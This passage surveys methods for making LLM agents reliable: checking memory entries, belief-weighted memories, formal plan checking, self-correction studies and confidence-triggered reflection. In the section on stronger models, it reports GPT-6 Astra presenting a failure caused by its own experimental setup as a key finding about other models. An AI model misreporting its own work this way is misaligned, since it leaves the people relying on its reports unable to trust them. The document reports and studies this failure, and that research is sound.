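One remedy is to test each entry before storing it. ProMem, a system by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, first adds events that the initial draft of the memory left out. It then tests each entry:

1. It finds the most relevant turn in the conversation.
2. A small model, of the kind that groups answers for semantic entropy, tests whether the entry follows from that turn. If it does, the entry stays.
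3. Otherwise, a language model splits the entry into single facts, and the small model tests each one.
4. The language model corrects or deletes any fact that fails.

This process flagged 8% of the facts extracted by GPT-4o-mini and 16% of those extracted by Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives results on HaluMem:

| Memory system | Facts captured | Entries correct | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
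| Mem0 | 42.9% | 86.3% | 53.0% |
| One extraction, no checks | 54.0% | 92.6% | 50.6% |
| ProMem without the fact test | 80.8% | 93.4% | 60.4% |
| ProMem | 81.4% | 94.7% | 63.4% |
| MemOS | 84.8% | 86.3% | 67.2% |

The fact test made only about 1% more of the entries correct, but it reduced the share of hallucinated answers from 21.4% to 17.4%. Much of ProMem's advantage over a single extraction came from recovering missing facts. MemOS answered the most questions correctly even though more of its entries were wrong, probably because it retrieves them well. MemOS's accuracy rose slightly, to 68.5%, when it used ProMem's entries instead of its own. ProMem used about 11,600 tokens per session, compared with 10,000 for Mem0.

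An agent that compares a memory entry with a single turn may reject facts that the user spread over several messages. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the memories not fully supported by their cited passages had support elsewhere in the earlier history. It also found that more detailed checking can reject valid memories.

The test shows only that an entry matches what someone said. The $600 budget would pass even after the user lowered it, because the user once gave that figure. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each entry with its source, time, supporting evidence, confidence and update history, so that an agent can later check more than the wording.

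### Holding memories as beliefs

An agent can also store a degree of belief with each memory and revise that belief with experience. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to represent the chance that a memory will help with a task. In the simplest version, both parameters start at 1, and each success adds 1 to $\alpha$ while each failure adds 1 to $\beta$. The expected chance of helping is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

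| Record of the memory | Success rate | $\alpha$, $\beta$ | Expected chance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | – | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Helped 1 time out of 1 | 100% | 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Helped 97 times out of 100 | 97% | 98, 4 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

A plain success rate would rank the memory with one lucky success above the one that helped 97 times.

The BEAM system uses a small trained model to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the memory and the current task, rather than counting successes directly, because advice that works on one task can fail on another. BEAM then draws a random value from each memory's distribution and uses the memories with the highest values, so memories with little evidence are still sometimes chosen. Afterward, it repeats the task, leaving out one memory at a time to find out which ones made a difference, and trains the model on the results.

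Across five sets of reasoning and coding problems, BEAM raised average accuracy from 48.2% without memory to 53.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 48.6% to 54.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best competing memory systems reached 49.5% and 52.1%, respectively.

These beliefs concern whether a memory is useful, which isn't the same as whether it is true. A false note that an airline refunds every fare could build up a good record as long as nobody cancels. BEAM also has to repeat each task several times and learn whether it succeeded, which is practical for mathematics problems but not for buying tickets.

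Another approach is to weight stored statements by how confidently someone worded them. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested this in 60 invented scenarios and found that it helped when confident statements tended to be true, but did harm when the false statement was the confident one. Kwon's results suggest that the memory product may also have added the confident wording itself.

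### Checking steps against formal rules

Memory entries are ordinary sentences, so comparing them with a plan takes judgment. If a developer writes the rules in a formal language, a program can check the plan against them exactly. In PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, each action has preconditions that must hold beforehand and effects that change the state. For example, the action "pay" could require a held seat and the user's approval. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the agent reaches that action and the final state meets the goal.

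In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) used PDDL to test four models. They wrote plain-language descriptions of 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks or assigning patients to hospital beds, including ten that were impossible. They checked every action against hidden formal rules.

The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the models wrote a complete plan in advance, but the best agent solved only 40% when they acted step by step. An agent could have read the whole task, made a complete plan and then carried it out, so the environment didn't cause this gap. Agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and about two thirds of their runs on solvable tasks ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Across both settings, the models recognized impossible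 tasks in only 9% of attempts.

The models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 without extended reasoning, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. They are still useful for comparing runs with and without a reviewer, which was a second call to the same model that checked each action using the same history. Broken preconditions ended 66% of runs with the reviewer and 67% without it. The reviewer couldn't query the state, so it had no new information with which to correct a mistake about the state.

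Developers can use some exact checks without writing a full PDDL model. *AgenticData* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-analysis system whose plans are trees of operations such as filtering, joining and sorting. A program traces the column names through the plan to find any that don't exist, and standard tools check the SQL and Python code. Language models check whether the plan answers the question. For example, a request for the ten largest loans needs a sorting step. Unlike the program's checks, these judgments can be wrong.

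The system also compares new plans with past ones. Each time the agent replaces one plan with another, it receives a reward $R$ of 1 if the validators accept the new plan and −1 if they reject it. The value of plan $S_t$ is then

$$v(S_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(S_{t+1})\big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, a plan followed by two rejected plans has a value of −1 + 0.1 × (−1) = −1.1. The plans with the highest and lowest values become examples of good and bad plans for similar tasks.

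The stored examples and lessons help more when the tasks are similar. They made accuracy about five times higher on algebra questions from a single question bank, but had little effect on Spider 2.0-Lite, whose questions cover many databases. Because the values come from the validators, a bad plan that they accept can also become an example to follow.

### When agreement is evidence

A plan and memory can agree and both be wrong. Their agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that they come from separate sources. Suppose the date in the plan is right 90% of the time and the date in memory is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the date is right in at least 99.4% of the cases where they agree (0.855 out of 0.860). If the agent copied the date from the plan into memory, the two always agree, and the date is still right only 90% of the time.

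Kwon found that giving agents a second source worked better than warning them about their memory. Labeling the memory about Alice "unverified" reduced wrong decisions for some models but had no effect on others. Telling the agents not to trust it made them refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. But when Kwon added an official directory, all three models tested made the right decision every time without referring any requests.

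The directory in this test was always correct, but a directory that drew on the same outdated memory would not have helped. For the flight agent, the best second source for the budget is therefore the user's latest message rather than another summary the agent wrote.

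## When does self-correction help?

When the flight agent finds a conflict between its plan and its records, it still has to fix the plan. To do that, it must be able to notice that something is wrong, locate the error and repair it. Suppose the agent searched for 21 May instead of 12 May, and the fares look unusually high. If it notices the high fares but doesn't trace them to the date, it may pick a cheaper flight on the wrong day.

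Revision can also spoil work that was right. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. One round of revision changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

If an agent is right 80% of the time, revision raises its accuracy only if the fraction of wrong answers it repairs, $r$, is more than four times the fraction of right answers it spoils, $s$. Repairing 30% of wrong answers and spoiling 10% of right ones would lower accuracy by 2 percentage points. For an agent that starts at 50%, the same rates would raise accuracy by 10 percentage points.

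### Early results with and without feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that the models of the time couldn't improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. Well-known methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion had reported gains, but *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* points out that they typically relied on a clear sign of failure or a known right answer to start a correction. With an answer key, which a deployed agent doesn't have, the system revises only wrong answers and so can't spoil right ones.

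Outside feedback did help models correct themselves. They repaired their code better when they saw the results of running it, and checked their answers better with search engines and calculators. Huang and colleagues also recommended comparing self-correction with a majority vote over several answers, because a developer could use the same computation for either.

Tyen and colleagues' *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models struggled to find mistakes but could often correct one once someone told them where it was. This may explain why models in *Are You Sure?* (2023) did worse after a user questioned their answers. A vague challenge doesn't show the model where any error is, and the model may take it as a hint that its answer was wrong.

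Later work still distinguished finding errors from repairing them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Li in which the chance of correction didn't consistently rise or fall with an error's depth in the reasoning. The paper also reports that training models to correct themselves has improved results, though with one such method, ReVISE, continued refinement sometimes made the output worse.

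### The same error in the user's text and the model's own

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. When the user's message says that 1 + 1 is 3, the model replies that the answer is 2. When the model has to continue from a reply of its own that already contains "The answer is 3", it stops without correcting the error.

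Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\Pr(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own text})}{\Pr(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}$$

For example, if a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text and 28% of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors came from trivial questions, word problems with an inserted mistake, and solutions in which a language model had made a real mistake. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models on which the test could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

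Models trained on long reasoning traces had a small or even negative blind spot. Tsui attributes this to their training data. In ordinary instruction data, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on" that mark a correction, while the typical example in two collections of reasoning traces contains 30 and 170. To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces containing corrections, nearly all of them from outside mathematics. The table gives blind spots before and after this training, along with those of two reasoning models built on Llama:

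| Model | Trivial questions | Word problems | Real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 97% | 89% |
| Same model after 5,306 traces | 9% | 35% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% | 69% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 11% | −3% | −5% |

A model with a small blind spot can still fail to correct most errors. The fine-tuned Llama reached the right answer in 23% of cases with real model errors and 30% of cases where the error was in the user's text.

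Adding the word "Wait" after the error also worked, without any training. It cut the average blind spot by 89.3% and raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But every item in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, which a developer who adds it to every step would also need to measure.

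Turning reasoning off can bring the blind spot back. Qwen3-14B recovered from 84% of errors in its own text with reasoning on and 12% with it off. Some of OpenAI's GPT-6 models return token probabilities only when reasoning is off, so a developer who uses them for a confidence score may lose some self-correction. Tsui didn't test GPT-6, so this would need checking.

The effect was much smaller for mistakes that models had made themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They knew enough to catch at least that share, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A model's own errors are probably harder to catch than inserted ones because the model found them plausible enough to write. Tsui suggests passing one agent's output to another as outside input, which could help with errors the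 second agent can recognize. But in the planning tests described earlier, a second call to the same model with the same history prevented almost no errors.

### Stronger models still miss their own mistakes

Stronger models can still misjudge their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its staff's work and graded their work by the standards it applies to employees. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Although the results contained evidence of the mistake, Astra didn't trace the missing answers to its own setup and reported them as a key finding about the models' abilities.

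Hong and colleagues concluded that a person still has to check such work and fix each mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the employee standard.

### Reflection aimed at a stated doubt

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, from Salesforce AI Research, describes a system that uses the agent's stated doubts to decide when to revise an action and what to look for. It needs no training or token probabilities. At each step:

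1. The agent proposes an action, states its confidence from 0 to 1, and explains what it is unsure about, what information may be missing and which alternatives it considered.
2. If its confidence is at or above a threshold, 0.85 by default, it carries out the action.
3. If not, the system sends the explanation back and asks for a new response that deals with those concerns. It samples three revisions in parallel, each with up to three rounds of refinement.
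4. The system groups identical actions and picks the one with the highest combined confidence.
5. If the agent has been working from only its last few steps and the best score is still below the threshold, the system loads the full history and repeats the reflection once.
6. The chosen action, its confidence and its explanation go into the agent's history, where later steps can use them.

The score in step 4 for an action $a$, with $N$ revisions and stated confidences $\hat c_k$, is

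$$S(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \hat c_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[a_k = a]$$

where the last factor is 1 if revision $k$ proposes action $a$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the flight agent is unsure of the date. Two revisions propose asking the user, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and one proposes searching for 12 May, with 0.95. Asking scores 1.5/3 = 0.50 and searching scores 0.95/3 = 0.32, so the agent asks, although the search had the highest single confidence. With three revisions, a single disagreement limits the best score to 0.67. At the default threshold, an agent with a short memory will therefore load its full history whenever the revisions disagree.

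In one task in ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. The plain agent found the bowl on a desk without a lamp, then spent the rest of its 50 steps looking around, picking up the bowl and putting it back. Its confidence never fell below 0.65. The system's agent wrote that it could see the bowl but no lamp, and that looking at the desk again was unlikely to help. This doubt triggered a reflection, after which the agent searched elsewhere and finished in about ten steps. The agent had identified the problem in its explanation, and its own observations confirmed it.

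### Gains in success and calibration

The table gives success rates on 140 tasks each from ALFWorld and WebShop, the simulated shop. The middle rows show other ways of using extra computation, and the last three rows show versions of the new system.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Third attempt, after learning from two failures (Reflexion) | 67.9% | 30.7% |
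| Reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote over six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Stored doubts, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection on low confidence, no stored doubts | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Full system | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Reflecting at every step scored about 8 points lower than the full system in ALFWorld and 9 points lower in WebShop. We can't attribute the whole gap to the trigger, because the full system also named the doubt and compared three revisions, whereas reflection at every step only asked the agent to check its action. The majority vote, a stronger comparison, achieved more than half of the full system's improvement in both environments without any reflection. With only 140 tasks, the full system's remaining lead of about 5 or 6 points could be chance.

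The improvement over the plain agent in ALFWorld is more certain. The full system succeeded on 20 of the 51 tasks that the plain agent failed, and failed on 5 of the 89 that it completed. If the two were equally good, a split as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The full system therefore repaired about 39% of failures and spoiled about 6% of successes. The paper reports these as 14.3% of failures and 3.6% of successes, but those percentages are shares of all 140 tasks. With the correct rates, the earlier formula gives 0.364 × 0.39 − 0.636 × 0.06, which is roughly the observed gain of 10.7 points.

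In one of the spoiled runs, the agent began correctly by finding a pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly below the threshold. The reflection step raised the possibility that the object was a pencil, so the agent searched a drawer and ran out of steps. The researchers suggest that the agent switch plans only if the new one is strictly better.

Stored doubts did little for success but a lot for calibration. The next table gives expected calibration error, where lower is better, using the last step's confidence and the lowest confidence of any step as scores for the run:

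| Method | ALFWorld, last | ALFWorld, lowest | WebShop, last | WebShop, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0.306 | 0.255 | 0.335 | 0.329 |
| Reflection at every step | 0.264 | 0.185 | 0.310 | 0.298 |
| Majority vote | 0.185 | 0.178 | 0.225 | 0.242 |
| Stored doubts, no reflection | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.185 | 0.138 |
| Reflection on low confidence, no stored doubts | 0.205 | 0.131 | 0.209 | 0.262 |
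| Full system | 0.174 | 0.093 | 0.188 | 0.210 |

Adding reflection to stored doubts made calibration worse in three of the four columns. Even the full system's last-step confidence in ALFWorld was a poor estimate of the probability of success. Its Brier score was 0.218, worse than the 0.191 that would result from assigning every run the system's success rate of 0.743. The confidence scores still ranked runs very well, so a developer with labeled runs could rescale them.

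### The added cost

In ALFWorld, reflection increased the tokens used per run by a factor of about 1.4. The paper argues that the higher success rate outweighs this increase, but its ALFWorld figures don't support that. Success rose by a factor of only 1.17, from 63.6% to 74.3%, so the tokens spent per completed task rose by about 20%. In WebShop, success rose by a factor of 1.46, so the same overhead would slightly reduce the tokens spent per completed task. Even when reflection uses more tokens per completed task, it may be worthwhile if mistakes are expensive. If a wrong booking costs $500, a developer may gladly pay 20% more for tokens to prevent it.

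Reflection sometimes saves steps. On the ALFWorld tasks that both agents completed, the full system took an average of 13.7 steps, compared with 16.2 for the plain agent. Saving steps helps most when each step uses a slow website or tool, because a few seconds of reflection can prevent several useless searches.

The threshold has a large effect on the cost. In a separate ALFWorld test with the full history available, the results were:

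| Threshold | Steps that triggered reflection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35% | 87.1% |
| 0.85 | 36% | 87.9% |
| 0.90 | 77% | 92.1% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 90.0% |

The best threshold triggered reflection on about three quarters of steps, which is close to reflecting at every step. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 more than doubled the number of reflections, and tool calls jumped similarly in Han and colleagues' tests.

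The system also improved research reports, but by less. On 100 research tasks, adding it to an existing research system that used Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the overall score from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100. In one task about Japan's elderly population, the agent expressed low confidence that its four planned searches would find official projections and replaced them with nine more specific ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the reports, so the scores depend on a model's judgment of quality rather than on verified facts.

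### Confidence after reflection

In the threshold test, confidence rose after more than 90% of reflections at every setting. The increases were often largest in runs that failed. The researchers call this "delusional confirmation". The agent starts with a justified doubt, invents a plausible reason to dismiss it, and goes ahead with a wrong plan at a confidence of, say, 0.9 instead of 0.5.

Part of the difference arises because successful runs often started above 0.9, which left little room for an increase, while failing runs started lower. The procedure can also raise confidence. Suppose an agent states 0.75 or 0.90 with equal probability, whatever the quality of its action, and a score of 0.75 triggers reflection. If the agent gets three tries to reach the threshold, it has an 87.5% chance of stating 0.90 at least once. The action is no more likely to be right, but the higher score goes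 into the history and may make the agent more confident at later steps.

Developers should use runs with known outcomes to calibrate an agent's confidence before and after reflection separately. It is also sensible to store both numbers, because a step whose confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.9 with no new observation deserves more suspicion than one whose confidence rose after an airline's website confirmed a fare rule.

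### Conditions for a useful correction

Self-correction is best supported when the model can use evidence from outside its own text. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, in Times Higher Education, describes a 12-week study of 936 AI research agents, which often withdrew their own mistaken claims before publication. But reviews based on a manuscript's text overlooked errors in the experimental code, and running the code and data caught flaws they had missed. Similarly, the flight agent can query the booking database again instead of rereading its own message that the seat is booked.

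The agent also needs to know where the error is. If it is only asked "Are you sure?", it may change parts that are right. Feedback such as "The search says 21 May, but the user's message says 12 May" identifies the field to correct and the evidence for the correction. When a program can compare the two dates, the developer doesn't have to rely on the model to find the mismatch.

Without such a check, the trigger has to separate wrong steps from right ones. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, of which 80 are right, and that revision repairs 40% of wrong steps and spoils 12% of right ones:

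| Steps the agent revises | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 8.0 | 9.6 | −1.6 |
| 35 chosen at random | 2.8 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| 35 chosen by a score (15 wrong, 20 right) | 6.0 | 2.4 | +3.6 |

The same revision method does harm when applied to every step but helps when a good score selects which steps to revise. The trigger in the last row has an AUROC of 0.75, and most scores in the agent tests described earlier were worse at ranking whole runs. A developer should therefore measure the repair and spoil rates on the agent's own tasks before turning reflection on.

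Self-correction can't repair every error, even if it starts exactly when it is needed. The full system also failed 31 of the 51 ALFWorld tasks that the plain agent failed. When a revision brings no new evidence and the doubt remains, another round is unlikely to help, so the agent should ask the user or stop before making a payment.
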